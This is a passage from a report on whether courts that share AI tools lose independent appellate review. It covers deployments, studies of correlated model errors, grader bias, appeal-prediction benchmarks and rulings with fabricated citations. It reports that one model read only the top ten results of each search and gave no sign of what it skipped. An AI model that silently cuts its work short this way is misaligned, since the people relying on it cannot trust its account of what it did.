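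Learned Hand combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so its answers may share weaknesses with those of seemingly unrelated products. About a dozen of the 51 California trial courts that answered reporters' requests for records said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so if an appellate judge used Copilot to check a ruling drafted with Learned Hand, an OpenAI model could have worked on both. That would depend on which model Learned Hand used for each task, which the company's announcements don't describe. Having one model check another's answer might catch some errors, but two courts using the same mix of models would still share the remaining errors.

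### State systems that choose for every judge

New York approves the same general-purpose AI tools for trial and appellate judges. Since October 2025, all judges and staff in the state's court system may use only generative AI programs that its technology division has approved, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). The policy covers judges from local trial judges in the system to those on the state's highest court. The initial list of approved tools included ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

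More than 200 judges and employees tested Copilot Chat. The court system planned to make it available to everyone afterwards and then reconsider whether anyone still needed ChatGPT. Its reason was confidentiality, since Copilot Chat doesn't learn from what users type and ChatGPT's public version might. Protecting sensitive documents is a good reason to restrict the list of approved tools, but the restriction makes it harder for an appellate judge to check a result with a different developer's model. Keeping both products would add less variety than it seems to, because Copilot relies heavily on OpenAI's technology.

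New York's policy warns that general-purpose AI is unsuitable for legal research and writing, and that an approved product may not suit every task. If judges follow this advice, the shared tools should have little direct influence on questions of law. They could still affect how judges understand a long file if people at both court levels ask the same model to summarise it. Judges can also forbid their staff to use an approved tool for a particular task, so two courts with access to the same tool may not use it in the same way.

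New Jersey built an internal tool on top of a publicly available language model. It had 11 users in early 2025 and now has more than 2,000 from courts across the state, according to Law360. Judges and staff upload documents and ask questions about them, so a trial judge and an appellate judge could give the tool the same contract or transcript. Appellate judges are probably among the users, but the published figure doesn't separate trial and appellate courts.

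Other courts have no official AI tool to share. Nichole Patton, a trial judge in Cook County, Illinois, told Law360 that her court had not authorized judges to use AI, and that no one knew whether any were using it anyway. A lack of contracts is therefore weak evidence that two courts work independently, because their judges may all have the same chatbot on their phones.

### China's common systems and alerts

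Chinese courts go further than most in giving trial and appellate judges the same systems. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court introduced Faxin, a legal language model that it intends as a basis for AI tools in courts nationwide. That year, courts in Shenzhen began using a system that helps judges at many stages of a case, including drafting the judgment, and it is now spreading to other cities. Shenzhen's intermediate court, which led the project, hears appeals from the city's district courts, so a trial judge and the judges reviewing the ruling can work in the same system. Decisions on appeal in China are normally final.

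Rules from 2020 also require judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, for example when the law offers no clear answer, and a later rule requires them to consult a national database of selected cases. Some courts have added software that compares a proposed result with earlier ones and alerts the judge if it deviates too far. These measures aim to make courts treat similar people alike, and an alert can catch a mistake, such as a sentence several years above the usual range.

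An alert from the software measures how far a ruling departs from earlier rulings, not whether it is right. Suppose most courts have misread a rule on compensation. The software would alert a trial judge who read the rule correctly, but not one who repeated the mistake. On appeal, it would again flag the correct reading, and a judge who wanted to adopt it would have to explain why the result departed from earlier rulings. Independent reviewers could still find the error, but correcting it would take more work than leaving it alone.

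Luo, who has done fieldwork in Chinese courts, claims that appeals there are losing their meaning. The alerts make this plausible, since a losing party gains little from a second court that consults the same system and faces the same pressure to conform. Fieldwork can reveal such pressures, which court statistics would miss, but it can't measure how many wrong rulings now stand that appellate judges would previously have corrected.

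The software's effect is also hard to separate from that of older practices. Chinese trial judges have long asked higher courts informally how to decide difficult cases. When the court that gave the advice later hears the appeal, the litigants don't get a fully independent review, even if no one has used AI. But appeals that bring new evidence, like nearly half of those in the Chinese dataset described earlier, should keep much of their value even if Luo is right about appeals that depend on a settled file.

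### England, Brazil and South Korea

The judiciary of England and Wales offers Microsoft's Copilot Chat to all judicial office holders, from volunteer magistrates to Court of Appeal judges. Trial and appellate judges therefore have the same general-purpose assistant on their official accounts.

At least one English appellate judge was using generative AI before the courts supplied it. Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal, said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the resulting paragraph into a judgment. He already knew the answer, so he could tell the paragraph was right. A judge who asks a model before forming a view can't check its answer this way, and is more likely to repeat an error that the trial judge took from the same model.

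In England, the tool could also influence a civil appeal at the permission stage, which a judge often decides from the papers. If that judge relied on an AI summary that left out the appellant's best argument, the full appeal might never take place.

Brazil's courts have developed many AI tools. The National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the country's courts, runs a platform called Sinapses that lets courts share AI models. Sharing is meant to keep courts from paying repeatedly for the same software, but it could also spread mistakes between trial and appellate courts. However, the existence of a national platform doesn't mean that a particular trial court and the court above it have adopted the same model.

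Brazil's top courts also have tools tailored to their own work. The Supreme Federal Court built Victor to help sort appeals by legal issue and later introduced MARIA, which drafts summaries and reports. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most questions of federal law, uses a system called Logos to analyse appeals and help draft decisions. These tools do different jobs from a trial judge's AI research tool, which may reduce the overlap in their errors. But a sorting tool can cause an appeal to fail without repeating the trial court's mistake, because if it puts a case in the wrong category, the judges may apply a standard ruling on an issue the appellant didn't raise.

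Ho and Martin report that South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own language model for sentencing, trained on internal court data, at a cost of more than $7 million. Building its own model gives the court control over its data and over when the model changes. But if trial and appellate judges both used it, they would be relying on a model trained on the courts' past sentences and, like Chinese judges, would have difficulty recognising when the usual sentence was wrong. There is no evidence yet that both levels rely on it.

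### Where trial and appellate courts overlap

The table sorts these systems by what the courts share. Its middle column lists places where trial and appellate judges have access to the same tool or database, even if no one has shown that they used it in the same appeal.

| What the courts share | Access at both levels | Likely or possible |
|---|---|---|
| The same AI product | U.S. federal courts (Westlaw with CoCounsel); New York (approved tools); England and Wales (Copilot Chat); Shenzhen | New Jersey; Brazil; South Korea, once its model is in use |
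| Different products with a common underlying model | New York (ChatGPT and Copilot Chat) | California; Brazil |
| Only the legal database | U.S. federal courts (Westlaw and Lexis); China (national case database) | Most courts that use commercial legal research |
| An AI-written draft that passes from trial court to appellate court | Not applicable, because only the trial court needs the tool | U.S. federal courts; Los Angeles; Shenzhen |

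Trial and appellate judges' use of the same product is the best documented of these arrangements, mainly because large contracts leave a public record. Shared models behind different products are harder to document and probably more common than the table suggests. A court system that wanted to keep its two levels independent would have to ask its vendors which models they use and require notice of any change.

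AI-written drafts are the hardest to trace. Judges in the federal survey rarely reported drafting case documents with AI, but they knew less about their clerks' use of it. Court policies in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document. If a research attorney drafts a ruling with AI and a judge then edits it, the ruling can therefore go up on appeal with no indication that AI was used.

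## Tests of AI models: shared errors, self-review and simulated appeals

A court system could give its trial and appellate judges models from different companies to keep their work independent. That would help only if the models make different mistakes. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving many models the same questions and comparing which ones each got wrong, though most of the questions were not about law.

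### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two large collections of models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. In one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. In the other collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

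Random choice is a low baseline, because exam writers include wrong options that look right, and those probably mislead models as well as people. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the figure, since two good models may both give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

Models from the same developer or with the same basic design matched more often, by 7 or 8 percentage points in the collection of 349 models. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this, since they make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent mistakes. But if most of the effect is real, two courts that each buy the best model available will tend to get models with similar weaknesses.

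Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A court that bought both would have thought it had two separate models.

Matching wrong answers do the most harm on questions with many possible answers. If the two courts' models identify different cases as the controlling precedent, the appellate judges can see that at least one is wrong, but they get no such warning if both models identify the same wrong case. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the harm depends on how often both models get the same question wrong.

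Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others. This counted wrong answers as correct when they matched the marking model's own, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it counted their right answers as wrong wherever the marking model had made a mistake. An appellate court that checked an AI-drafted ruling with an older or cheaper model could expect that model to object to correct passages and miss errors the two models share.

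### Nine models, about two votes

Researchers often have language models grade other models' answers, and some use a panel of several graders in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. How well this works depends on the error correlation. If n graders have an average error correlation of r, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent graders. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent errors divides the variance by n, but correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)r, which cancels much of the gain.

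Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391. The formula therefore gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, which means the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more models would hardly have helped, because at that correlation a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent models.

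A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent graders with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with an expected number of fewer than one if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

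Human annotators did much better on the same measure, at 5.79 effective votes. But the comparison favors the annotators, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer, so most of them could never be wrong together. Some of the models' shared "errors" may also reflect a consistent interpretation of the instructions that differs from the annotators'.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two chatbot replies was better. Their main panel had ten graders, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between graders was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders.

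The results for stronger models are more relevant to courts. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4 independent votes. Across all the leading models tested, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Adjusting for how hard each question was for the small models barely changed the correlations. Switching companies therefore added about as little independence as switching between versions of one company's model.

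Paying for a better model may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a fast and cheap classifier that gives a verdict without writing any text. They took Jev's most confident wrong verdicts and compared them with three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same vendors made the same errors too. On graded scales, though, nearly all the models gave lower marks than the human raters, who may have followed unwritten conventions.

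Human appellate judges also discuss cases, which can expose a mistake that a vote would leave in place. But when three AI models criticised one another's verdicts over several rounds in *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), accuracy fell in every arrangement, whether the three were different models or copies of one. Taking a majority vote without discussion raised accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. The models were small and could see the correct answer while grading, so the result may not apply to stronger models working on open legal questions.

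Unlike appellate judges, the graders in these tests answered short questions at the same time, without a long trial record to read or a losing party's brief to show them where the mistake was. Appeals are also likely to raise harder questions. The number of effective votes doesn't apply to appeals, because an appellate court can overrule the trial court instead of averaging its vote with the trial court's. The correlation is still useful, since it is the r in the earlier calculation of how many wrong rulings appeals correct.

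### When a model checks its own work

A judge can ask a model to check a draft in the same conversation that produced it or in a new one. In the same conversation, the model's input includes everything that led to the draft. In a new conversation, the input includes only the draft, but the model still has the same training and any errors about the law that came from it. An appellate judge would normally be using a new conversation, because the trial judge's conversation isn't included in the case file.

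*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in fresh and old sessions by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. The score combined the share of planted errors that the model found with the share of its objections that were sound, so a perfect reviewer would get 100%. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%. A single review in the old session scored 27.1%, and that difference could be due to chance. A second review in the old session scored 21.7%, too far below the fresh review to be put down to chance.

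A fresh session therefore helps somewhat, mainly by avoiding the harm of asking again in the old one. But Song planted the errors, so they were not mistakes that the model tended to make. A fresh session could help a court less when the model itself has misread a statute.

Repeating a review turns up new points. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that reviews by the same model had 52.2% of their findings in common. An appellate judge who repeated the trial judge's exact query might therefore see a problem that the first run missed. Repetition helps with errors that the model catches on some runs and not others, but it won't reveal that the model misreads a clause every time. The paper also cites earlier work in which models became less accurate when they tried to correct their own reasoning with no outside information.

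Another remedy is to reword the question, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the ten-grader panel, Hossain and colleagues gave each of the five models two prompts, one to compare the two replies directly and one to score each reply first. On one set of questions, the same model's errors under the two prompts were slightly less correlated than the errors of different models. On another set they were clearly more correlated, by 0.19. Rewording was sometimes as good as switching models, but there was no way to predict when. Kohli tried three prompts and two randomness settings, and the nine models remained worth between 2 and 2.5 votes.

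Ho and Martin describe research in which models' answers about the ordinary meaning of legal terms changed a great deal with the exact phrasing of the question. Two courts that worded a question differently might therefore get different answers from the same model because of the wording rather than the law.

### The pull of an earlier ruling

Appellate judges who use AI will usually show it the ruling under review, so it matters whether a model's answer shifts towards a decision someone has already made. Several tests suggest that it does. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave model graders scores labelled as earlier judgments, and found that this made the graders' own scores less independent. It adds that seeing earlier scores isn't always harmful for human raters, because it can steady ratings that would otherwise vary a lot.

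*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment with 12 models in which the tone of earlier messages shifted later judgments, especially on items the models were uncertain about. Its own experiment tested the influence of past cases, which legal research products routinely give to models. Past approvals made a new approval more likely, while strong facts in the past cases made it less likely because the new case looked weaker by comparison. Retrieving a slightly different set of precedents could therefore change a model's answer, even if every case was genuine and relevant.

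*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT models' verdicts in simplified criminal cases depended on the order of the evidence or on having to give an interim verdict. Neither should affect the result, but both affected GPT-4o and, to a lesser extent, the newer GPT-5.2. Instructions designed to remove the effects did not do so reliably. Because the interim verdict was the model's own, its position was closer to that of a judge who has already formed a view than to that of one reading somebody else's ruling.

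A false statement inside a question can mislead a model more directly. Ho and Martin had a model answer the questions judges asked in the D.C. Circuit's TikTok case. One question misstated the Supreme Court's holding in an earlier national security case, and the model accepted the misstatement and reasoned from it. An appellate judge who pastes in a ruling that misdescribes a precedent and asks whether the conclusion follows could get the same result.

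*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites experiments in which models gave the most credit to text labelled as an expert's, less to text labelled as another person's, and the least to text labelled as AI-written. Appeals to authority raised scores even when the instructions warned against them. A trial judge's name on a ruling is an appeal of this kind. Letting a model look up the evidence itself is not a complete safeguard, because the paper reports that models able to do so still showed confirmation bias.

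None of these experiments used a real ruling and a real appeal. The test proposed earlier for human judges, which pairs the same file with opposite rulings, would be far easier to run on a model because a model can read the file thousands of times.

### A taste for AI-written text

If models prefer their own writing, an appellate court that used the trial court's model would tend to approve drafts written with it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found that every one favoured its own output, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. The bias sometimes extended to related models. When models based on Alibaba's Qwen judged one another's output, they favoured it in nine of the 12 pairings.

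*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) instead found that models prefer model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a model that a text is its own or another model's can bias the grade it gives in either direction.

Giving the appellate court a different model removes the bias if each model mainly favours its own writing, but not if all models favour AI prose. In the second case, the person most at risk is an appellant who wrote a brief without AI to challenge a ruling that a model drafted. Any model that compares the two texts may rate the ruling as more convincing for reasons unrelated to the law.

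### Predicting and writing appeal decisions

Two Chinese datasets test models on appeals themselves. In the AppealCase dataset of 10,000 civil cases, Huang and colleagues gave 20 models the trial court's judgment and the appellant's demands. The models had to predict whether the appellate court would overturn the judgment and why. Where the parties had brought new information, the models also received the appellate court's account of the facts. The F1 score balances missed reversals against wrongly predicted ones and gives rare outcomes the same weight as common ones.

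In *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task with 7,351 pairs of judgments. The model had to write the appellate court's judgment from the trial judgment and any new facts. The researchers also recorded how often it predicted the right result.

| Model | AppealCase, no new information (F1) | AppealCase, new information (F1) | AppellateGen, right result |
|---|---|---|---|
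| Doubao-1.5-pro | 44.6 | 54.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40.5 | 57.4 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.1 | 54.8 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.6 | 44.8 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 40.3 | 50.0 | 60.1% |
| DISC-LawLLM (specialised in Chinese law) | 30.1 | 23.1 | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | – | – | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, working in four steps | – | – | 67.2% |

The four steps were to identify the disputed issues, search for the relevant statutes, predict the result and write the judgment. Most models scored better in AppealCase when there was new information, probably in part because the appellate court's account of the facts contains clues to the court's conclusion.

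The best system on AppellateGen was wrong in about 33 of every 100 test cases. A program that always answered "affirm" would be wrong in only 10.7% of the whole dataset, because that is how often the appellate courts reversed, a rate close to the Chinese national one. If the test cases had the same mix, at most 11 of the system's 33 errors could be missed reversals, so it would have overturned at least 22 judgments that the real court upheld. A court that acted on its predictions would reverse far more often than it does now.

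These scores are also out of date, because the models come from 2025 or earlier. A newer model would probably do better on both Chinese datasets. Ho and Martin report that the best model now scores nearly 89% on LegalBench, a broad set of legal reasoning tasks. They also describe a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' answers in about 75% of comparisons.

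Both datasets treat the appellate court's decision as the right answer, so a model with a perfect score would reproduce that court's mistakes along with its corrections. Such a score would not mean that the model could find trial courts' errors. AppellateGen also leaves out the appellant's arguments, which in a real appeal are the main guide to what went wrong.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the examination for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but under 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners remarked that the best drafts, notably GPT-4.1's, looked at first glance like real judicial documents. An appellate judge short of time might therefore miss bad reasoning in such a draft.

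Models may also focus too closely on the issues the lawyers raise. When Ho and Martin had a model write questions for a D.C. Circuit panel to ask at oral argument, it gave each issue about as much attention as the briefs did. Human judges often use oral argument to explore what the lawyers avoided. A model that follows the briefs will rarely find an error that neither side mentioned, whichever company made the model.

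### GPT-4o as an appellate judge

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated on GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 U.S. federal judges. The experiment simulates an appeal from a war crimes conviction at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions varied how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed and whether the trial court's decision was consistent with precedent. According to *Cyber-U*, a 2025 column by Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, GPT-4o received the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the trial court's opinion and the statute.

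Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the human judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to take sympathy into account, but it kept dismissing sympathy as legally irrelevant. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), treats this as a weakness, on the assumption that experienced judges are better at the job than students.

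The result is partly encouraging for error correction. GPT-4o's answer depended on whether the decision under review fitted the precedents, so it did not simply approve whatever it was given. It would probably have reversed a trial judge who had ignored a clear precedent out of sympathy. But the experiment supplied the precedent, and in a real appeal someone has to find it first.

In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a follow-up in which human judges and AI models decided which state's or country's law applied to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Two courts using the same model on such a question would both be right, leaving nothing to correct on appeal,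 so the model's consistency is a drawback only where the model is wrong.

Models may differ more on questions of principle. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or a choice between performing and paying damages. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner, who works for the legal AI company Filevine, argues that choosing a language model now means taking a side in that debate. If Rizner is right, appellate judges who use a different model than the trial judge used could get a real second opinion on the proper remedy for a broken contract. A different model would help less in spotting an overruled case, where there is a right answer and leading models may all miss it.

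### Research products before and after language models

Legal databases returned quite different results for the same search before any of them used a language model. In a 2017 comparison, the law librarian Susan Nevelow Mart entered the same searches in six databases, including Westlaw, Lexis and Google Scholar, and looked at the first ten cases each returned. On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database, and about 7% appeared in all six. About 67% of Westlaw's results and 57% of Lexis's were relevant, compared with roughly 40% for the newer databases.

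Two judges who used different databases therefore started from different lists of cases, even when they typed the same words. They may still have reached the same conclusions, since several cases can support one rule and many of the unique results were irrelevant. But the different lists gave the second judge a fair chance of finding a case that the first had never seen. Judges could also scroll past the tenth result and follow citations from one case to another.

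Ho and Martin recall that leading AI research products gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time in a 2024 Stanford test, which Ho co-wrote. Vendors had promised that adding search to a language model would end invented authorities. The test counted an answer as hallucinated if it invented a case, was wrong, or cited a source that didn't support it. The products have changed since, so the figures are out of date.

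Newer results are mixed. Ho and Martin report that when researchers asked for every federal crime in the U.S. Code, a Westlaw AI tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and listed 121 that do not exist. On state unemployment insurance rules, the Westlaw and Lexis tools scored 4% to 39% below a standard system that combines search with a language model. In August 2026, Ho and Martin asked Westlaw's tool to compare the open-meetings laws of ten states. For Pennsylvania, it analysed a pension funding law instead, and it gave no answer for Tennessee, which has an open-meetings law. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, also made mistakes but did substantially better on at least seven of the ten states.

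These tests require surveys of many statutes, which is harder than finding the leading case on one point, so the tools may do better on a judge's ordinary searches. Ho and Martin also want courts to have access to general-purpose models, and their examples support that position. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis could respond with their own results, but both declined to take part in other comparisons of legal AI products.

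General-purpose models also miss documents when they search. When asked to review about 88,800 public comments on a federal rule, Claude Fable 5 produced a useful memo in 18 minutes. But it had read only the top ten results of each search, apparently to save money, and nothing in the memo showed what the model had skipped. If agents at both courts limit their searches in the same way, they will tend to leave out the same documents.

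Published tests of legal research products usually report each product's accuracy but not which mistakes the products share, so they can't show whether one product would catch another's errors.

### How much independence a different model would buy

The results from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Suppose the trial court's model gets 80 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, about the error rate of the three leading models they tested, and the appellate judges put the same questions to a second model.

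| Second model | Its error rate | Error correlation with the first | Errors it catches, out of 80 | Right answers it disputes, out of 920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, fully independent | 8% | 0 | 74 | 74 |
| Another company's leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| Small open model | 34% | 0.07 | 44 | 304 |
| Same model, same answer every time | 8% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Another company's leading model would catch about 40% of the first model's errors, less than half of what an independent model would catch. When two equally good models disagree, each is right half the time, so the second model can't show which answer is correct. The appellate judges would need to research the 64 questions on which the models disagree. Both models would be wrong on another 48 questions, and nothing would alert the judges to those errors.

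The small model catches more of the leading model's errors, and its own errors are almost unrelated to them. But the appellate judges would have to look into 348 disagreements to find 44 errors, and they would soon stop taking the disagreements seriously. To be useful, a second model has to be accurate and make different errors from the first, but current models that are very accurate tend to make similar errors.

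Using separate tools would modestly reduce the number of wrong final rulings. In the earlier example of AI tools that cut each court's error rate to 4%, a shared tool with an assumed correlation of 0.8 left 37 wrong rulings in 1,000 cases, and fully independent tools left 27. Separate tools with a correlation of 0.56 would leave about 34. This assumes that judges always adopt their tools' answers. Judges who do their own reading, and lawyers who point out mistakes, would lower the correlation between the courts' errors whether the tools were shared or separate.

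The estimate is rough because its correlation comes from questions about chatbot replies. Separate legal research products may be more independent than the estimate implies if they search different databases in different ways, as Mart's comparison suggests. When both models summarize the record, they may be less independent because they read the same pages.

Before buying, a court system could put settled legal questions to both products, as in the first step of the two-court experiment proposed earlier, and measure what share of the first product's errors the second avoids. To estimate that share to within 10 percentage points, it would need nearly 100 errors by the first product, which would take roughly 1,200 questions if that product is wrong 8% of the time.

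## Reported cases: AI errors in court rulings and how they were caught

The kinds of errors models make in tests have also appeared in real rulings, some of which have gone to higher courts. The best-known case is about a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges.

### Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch

A group of teachers, students, parents and organisations sued to stop the law, and on July 20, 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge, blocked it with a temporary restraining order. According to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It attributed four phrases to the law that aren't in it, including "critical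 race theory". It also cited written statements from four people who, in the appellate judges' words, "may not even exist".

The explanation for this came from a senator's inquiry, not from the appeal. Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate in October 2025. Wingate (2025) replied through the courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool that answers questions from web searches, as a "foundational drafting assistant". The clerk's early draft then went onto the docket, the court's official list of filings, without the usual review.

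The state's lawyers noticed the errors within two days and asked for a clarification, which the plaintiffs did not oppose. The court replaced the order with a corrected version, also dated July 20. But the corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the federal appellate court for Virginia and nearby states. Two reporters couldn't find the case, and *AI ruling?* (Vance and Bose, 2025) reported this on July 28, almost 15 months before the appellate court ruled.

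The state then asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket because it expected an appeal and wanted the appellate judges to have a complete record, News From The States reports. Wingate refused. According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, he relied on a rule that lets judges correct clerical mistakes. He later told Grassley that leaving a flawed opinion on the record would be confusing, and that by "clerical" he meant a failure to check information, not an error in the core legal reasoning.

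When a trial court removes a faulty order from the record, it can also remove the evidence of how it reached its decision. In a Mississippi DEI case, the state had attached a copy of the original order to a later motion, and the 5th Circuit judges wrote that they were "grateful" and "lucky" to have it (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

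Wingate then granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked the law until a final ruling, and the state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appellate court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. In August 2026 its clerk told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether another trial judge should take over the case. At the hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, accepted that the errors were serious but said it was "not as if AI told Judge Wingate" to grant the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). He also argued that Wingate had decided before the AI draft existed (Pittari, *State argues Fifth Circuit should remand Mississippi's anti-DEI law case*). One of the appellate judges asked whether the panel could be confident that invented citations had not swayed the result (Law360, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*).

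McDuff's argument is somewhat persuasive, because judges often know how they will rule before anyone drafts the reasons. But if a model invents support for the draft, the judge may never notice that real support is missing.

On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and told the chief judge of the trial court to reassign the case to another judge. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, called the trial court proceedings "a botch job" and accused the trial court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of ignoring and manipulating the governing law. Another judge joined the whole opinion. The third, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contains the orders.

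Before the appeal, the state's lawyers had found the invented parties and quotations, and reporters had found the missing case. The appeal added a remedy, since neither the state nor a newspaper could remove Wingate from the case.

The Fifth Circuit also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents. Such errors are a better test of a second court's value, because looking up a citation won't expose them. But nobody has shown that AI caused the misreadings, and Smith's remark about an "AI agent" is only a guess. Wingate may have misread the precedents without AI, or the appellate judges may have disagreed with a defensible reading.

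### Fake cases in a lawyer's draft

The errors in *Shahid v. Esaam* came from a lawyer rather than the judge's staff. Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in Georgia in 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, only by publishing a notice. She had moved to Texas, and in October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. Watkins (2025) wrote for the Georgia Court of Appeals that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have prepared the order. Lynch had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing.

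Shahid pointed out the fake cases when she asked the appellate court to review the order, and again in her brief. Lynch did not address the point in the responding brief and cited more fake cases. Of the brief's 15 case citations, 11 were either invented or had nothing to do with the argument. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to support a request that the appellate court award Lynch's client attorney's fees. The judges searched for that case by name, citation and what it had supposedly decided, and found nothing. On June 30, 2025, they vacated the trial court's order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the law allowed.

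This is the closest any reported case comes to two courts receiving the same AI material. One lawyer, Lynch, gave both courts fake authorities, and only the trial judge accepted them. That is encouraging, but Shahid had warned the appellate judges before they read Lynch's brief, so it is unclear whether they would have checked its citations without the warning.

Shahid's appeal could easily have failed because she had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, Georgia's appellate judges normally presume that the trial judge followed the law, and so they can't review the findings on the evidence. The two fake cases rebutted that presumption because the error was visible in the order itself. If the order had misdescribed real cases instead, Shahid might have had much more trouble overcoming the lack of a transcript.

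The court made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the fake cases into the order, because it reviews errors of law and can't hear new evidence. It did suspect AI, and noted that the 73% share of bad citations in Lynch's brief was consistent with a general-purpose language model. It cited research in which three early models gave false answers at least 75% of the time when asked about the core ruling in a real case. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages measure different things and careless people can also give wrong answers or bad citations. A litigant who suspected that the trial judge and the appellate judges had relied on the same AI tool would face the same obstacle, since the record rarely contains anything about the tool.

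### A withdrawn opinion in New Jersey

Julien Neals, a federal trial judge in New Jersey, corrected an AI-assisted ruling before any appellate court saw it. In the ruling, issued on June 30, 2025, he refused to dismiss a suit by shareholders who accused the drug company CorMedix of lying about one of its products. Neals (2025) told the same senator that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that an early draft had gone onto the docket by mistake.

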